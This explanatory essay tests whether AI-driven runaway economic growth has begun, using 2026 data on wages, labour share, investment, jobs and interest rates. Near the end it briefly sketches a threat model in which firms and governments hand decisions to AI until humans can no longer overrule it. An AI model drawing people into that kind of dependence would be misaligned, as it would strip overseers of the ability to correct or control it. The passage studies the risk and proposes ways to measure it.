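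The decline began in the 1970s, so much of it has nothing to do with AI. Economists cited by Hindustan Times and CBS News blame cheap imports, weaker unions, changes in tax law and the rise of a few very large firms. The recent fall has coincided with a boom in domestic corporate profits, which before tax reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. AI could contribute to this without replacing any workers, because capital's share rises if Nvidia earns a large profit on each chip it sells to a data centre. Jason Draho of the bank UBS points out that competition could reduce such profits.

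We can use wages to tell these explanations apart. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages accelerate along with output. But actual hourly pay rose only 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported a 0.1% fall for the year to the second quarter. Capital's share is therefore rising without the wage growth that accompanies it in his model.

### Investment, prices and jobs

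Nordhaus's model predicts rapid investment in the early stages of runaway growth, and investment is booming. Money and Banking estimates that AI-related investment was adding about one percentage point to annual growth by early 2026, slightly less than the peak in 1999. The estimate covers all information-processing equipment, software, and research and development, so some of this spending has little to do with AI.

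Jason Furman's estimate is much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he calculates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3% in total. Most of the money is spent on imports, which add to another country's GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that buys imported equipment, American GDP directly rises by only $3 billion. Including the effect of the stock market boom raises his estimate to about 0.6%.

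Both estimates mainly concern demand. Construction raises GDP in the year it takes place, even if nobody finds a profitable use for the building. To support Nordhaus's hypothesis, the finished capital would have to raise output by enough to pay for still more capital. Furman calls the evidence for productivity gains so far "debatable and not large". The investment boom of 1999 ended in a crash, so a similar boom now is weak evidence of runaway growth.

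Relative prices are the most favourable evidence for it. Genewein and colleagues' conservative estimate was that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, while Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold. If customers' prices fell as fast as costs, the quantity they bought rose 48-fold. The implied elasticity is

ln 48 / ln 4 ≈ 2.8

which is far above 1. But it is probably much too high as an estimate of substitution. People were also discovering a new product that kept improving, so many would have bought more even at a constant price, and Anthropic may have won some customers from other companies. AI companies' revenue is also too small a part of the economy for even very elastic demand to have much effect on total growth yet.

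Employment is hard to use as a test because Nordhaus's basic model assumes that everyone has a job. He also considers a version with two kinds of workers, one of which machines can fully replace. Those workers' wages fall with the price of machines until working is no longer worthwhile. He compares them to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand until adding machines arrived.

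HRD America reports that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and that payrolls fell by 6,000. Job growth had already slowed from 2 million in 2024 to 584,000 in 2025, but immigration policy is a strong rival explanation to AI. The National Foundation for American Policy estimates, according to UA.News, that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. If fewer people are looking for work, hiring can slow without raising unemployment.

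Money and Banking cites research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Gimbel and colleagues, by contrast, find that the mix of occupations has been broadly stable.

Even large effects could be hard to see in economy-wide totals. UA.News reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6–7% of jobs while firms adopt it. Spread over ten years, that would be about 90,000 American jobs a month, less than 2% of the around 5.3 million that people already leave or lose each month.

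### Do the tests react too late?

Nordhaus presents his tests as early warnings, but official statistics can be slow to show a change. Daly recalls that figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in American productivity, although revised data later put its start before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the figures because they didn't fit the surge in computer investment. He found better evidence in individual firms, such as trucking companies that used satellite navigation to avoid running empty trucks.

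Economists can also make the same mistake for years. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Money and Banking compared first estimates of the US gap with current ones for 111 quarters and found that they differed by an average of 1.2 percentage points. From 2002 to 2014, the first estimates were always too pessimistic.

Errors of this size would hide the beginning of a transformation, but not the later stages. If productivity growth doubled every two years from its present 2.1%, it would reach 4.2% in late 2028, when people might still argue about revisions or a temporary boom, and 8.4% in late 2030, when they could hardly do so. In this example, the tests would give between two and five years' warning before growth passed 20% in 2033.

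That might be too little time to prepare. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AI. They think it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop, and they point out that people have to prepare for such risks before there is clear evidence of the capabilities. They argue for acting early because the possible harm is so large, so their argument doesn't depend on Nordhaus being wrong about the most likely date.

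Money and Banking recommends watching quantities that should respond sooner, including the share of working hours that use AI, AI's share of electricity consumption, and movement between jobs. These could show within a year or two whether AI is spreading quickly. But they are less closely tied to what Nordhaus wanted to predict, because AI could assist most working hours and still add only modestly to growth.

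Nordhaus extended past trends at a constant rate, but his model predicts that capital will accumulate faster and faster. If runaway growth were coming, arrival dates calculated from the early, slow part of the trends would tend to be too late.

### Past substitution and a new kind of capital

The tests also assume that capital will replace labour in the future roughly as it did in the past. Nordhaus's own example of aircraft pilots gives a reason to doubt this. Output per pilot doubles when a crew goes from two pilots to one, but it has no limit when the crew goes from one to none, so data from the first change are little help in predicting the effect of the second.

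Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that people and machines would switch from complements to substitutes once machines could do every essential task. Economic growth could then rise towards the rate at which the world accumulates computing power and robots, which the paper estimates at 20–30% a year. An elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 in today's data would not be evidence against their argument, because today's economy still needs people for some essential tasks.

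*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) shows how runaway growth could occur without σ ever passing 1 in the way Nordhaus's test requires. In its model, doing a task produces data, and AI systems trained on that data get better at the task. Firms use a worker or a machine for each task, whichever is cheaper. The tasks can be poor substitutes for one another, so at any moment capital may look like a complement to labour. But the data never wear out, machines take over more tasks, and extra output pays for more capital, so growth eventually explodes.

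Their model also predicts that wages will stagnate in the long run, instead of soaring as in Nordhaus's, because workers produce the data that train their replacements. Weak pay growth and a falling labour share, as in 2026, fit this model better than Nordhaus's. But these trends fit explanations based on unions and market power just as well, so they are only weak evidence of whether an explosion is coming.

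These models make the tests less useful for forecasting, but they don't provide evidence that σ will change or that automation will reach every task. People still do many tasks that machines can't. The tests remain useful for checking whether runaway growth has already begun, and the results for productivity and pay clearly indicate that it hasn't.

The choice of period also matters. In the EA Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objects that Nordhaus relies on fairly short data series and strong assumptions about how technology works. Davidson notes that growth in output per head in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years, whereas growth in total world output has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. A simple model by David Roodman, fitted to the long record, gives much more support to a future growth explosion. But the same commenter thinks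 that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so decades of relative stagnation are a reason to add at least 20 to 40 years to the date Roodman's model projects. Population growth may also have driven much of the earlier acceleration, and is unlikely to do so again.

### Free and novel goods

Official statistics may miss much of what AI provides, since GDP excludes the value of free chatbot answers. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, made a similar argument in 2015 about phones and apps from Silicon Valley.

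Nordhaus used smartphone cameras to estimate how much benefit economic statistics miss. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and was about as good as a separate camera costing $100 to $200. People were also taking 20 times as many photographs as before. He estimated the uncounted benefit at about $25 billion a year, which is roughly a tenth of what Americans spent on phones and internet services but tiny compared with American GDP. He also used an estimate of the benefits that statisticians missed by including mobile phones too late, which would add only about 0.05 percentage points a year to consumption growth.

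GDP might leave out much of the value of free AI services. If 200 million Americans would each pay $500 a year for services they now get free, the missing value would be $100 billion, or about 0.3% of US GDP. These numbers are hypothetical, but even ten times as much would raise GDP only once, by about 3%. For runaway growth to go unmeasured, the missing value would have to grow by a larger share of GDP every year.

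Free goods also can't explain weak results in business. If a free AI tool helps an airline run more flights with the same staff, the airline's measured productivity still rises. This argument works well for goods and services that statisticians already measure well, but it is less convincing for hospitals or universities, because statisticians often struggle to measure the quality of their services.

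### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might give an earlier signal, because investors buy and sell according to what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expect a transformation should save less, either because everyone will soon be rich or because everyone may soon be dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to pay higher real interest rates (rates after inflation).

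A standard formula for the first case is

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, the real interest rate is 3% when people expect consumption to grow by 2%, and 11% when they are certain it will grow by 10%.

Uncertainty makes the effect much smaller. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that consumption will grow by 10% a year for 30 years, and an 80% chance that it will grow by 2%. With the same values of ρ and θ, the rate on a 30-year bond rises only from 3% to about 3.7%. If the chance of faster growth is 50%, the rate is still only about 5%. The rise is small because the bond pays out in both futures, and its owner values the money more in the poorer one. A 20% chance that everyone dies within 30 years would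 also add about 0.7 percentage points to the rate.

Chow and his coauthors found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. They first argued in early 2023, when long-term real rates were low, that markets did not expect a transformation within about 30 years. The calculation above suggests that low rates are good evidence against investors being nearly certain of a transformation, but weaker evidence against their giving it a 10% or 20% chance.

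In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, including yields on inflation-protected bonds. In their model, this means investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity.

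This finding is direct evidence against the idea that each release convinced investors a transformation was closer. But prices respond only to surprises, so an impressive release could still have lowered investors' expectations if they had expected an even better model. There were few major releases in the period, and yields move for many other reasons. The study ends before most of the progress that changed forecasters' minds in 2026.

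High interest rates today would not show that investors had changed their minds either. In November 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat's *إنتاجية العاملين في الولايات المتحدة تقفز 3.6 % خلال الربع الثالث* reported that the Federal Reserve was keeping its main rate between 3.75% and 4%, and that economists expected an increase in December. It linked the pressure on prices to the war with Iran. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise long-term real rates, even if lenders expected only an ordinary return.

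Investors can also be wrong, and those who expect a catastrophe have little reason to trade on that belief, since they could not spend the profits afterwards. Market prices are therefore a useful summary of what people with money at stake believe, and a check on claims that everyone now expects a transformation, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will happen.

### Evidence from outside economics

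All these tests concern growth, income or investment, but a society could change in kind in other ways, such as in who makes its decisions. Growiec and Prettner expect firms and governments to hand important decisions to AI because those that did so would outcompete slower, human-run rivals. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. People could remain formally in charge but give up decisions in practice, as a judge would by approving every sentence an AI system recommended. Researchers could look for this change by recording who can overrule an AI system, how often they do, and whether they still know enough to make the decision themselves.

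Nordhaus examined whether machines were replacing people in the American military and found that pay had risen slightly as a share of defence spending over two decades. This is reasonable evidence that the armed forces still depended on people, but it doesn't show who made the decisions. If an army kept all its soldiers and let software choose the targets, pay's share of spending would stay the same despite a major change in who controlled the use of force.

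Researchers could also examine how firms and states are organised. If AI agents took over coordination, companies might need few managers, and very small groups of people might run very large businesses. If most income went to capital, a government that relies on taxing wages would need another source of revenue. Governments might also depend less on the cooperation of officials and soldiers. In Nordhaus's scenario, workers receive a vanishing share of income, but people still benefit through the stock they own and the taxes that companies pay. Wage rates would then matter less to most families than who owned the machines and who could tax them.

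People's occupations are easier to observe, though job titles change slowly. Money and Banking cites research by Simon and colleagues that AI has so far mostly changed what people do within their jobs, rather than moving them between occupations. Surveys of how workers spend their day would show such changes sooner than a census of occupations. A deeper change would be a large fall in the share of adults who support themselves mainly by working, especially if young people stopped training for careers they no longer expected to have.

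Such evidence is partly independent of the economic indicators, because an investment boom doesn't by itself change who commands an army or how most families get their income. Historians would still have to judge how much change was enough, and whether it would last. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's criterion of practical irreversibility helps, because researchers can sometimes check whether an organisation could go back to working without AI. For example, a hospital could go back if it can switch off its AI systems for a week and still treat patients normally. The change would be very hard to undo if the hospital had lost the staff who could work without those systems and no other hospital trained such people any more.
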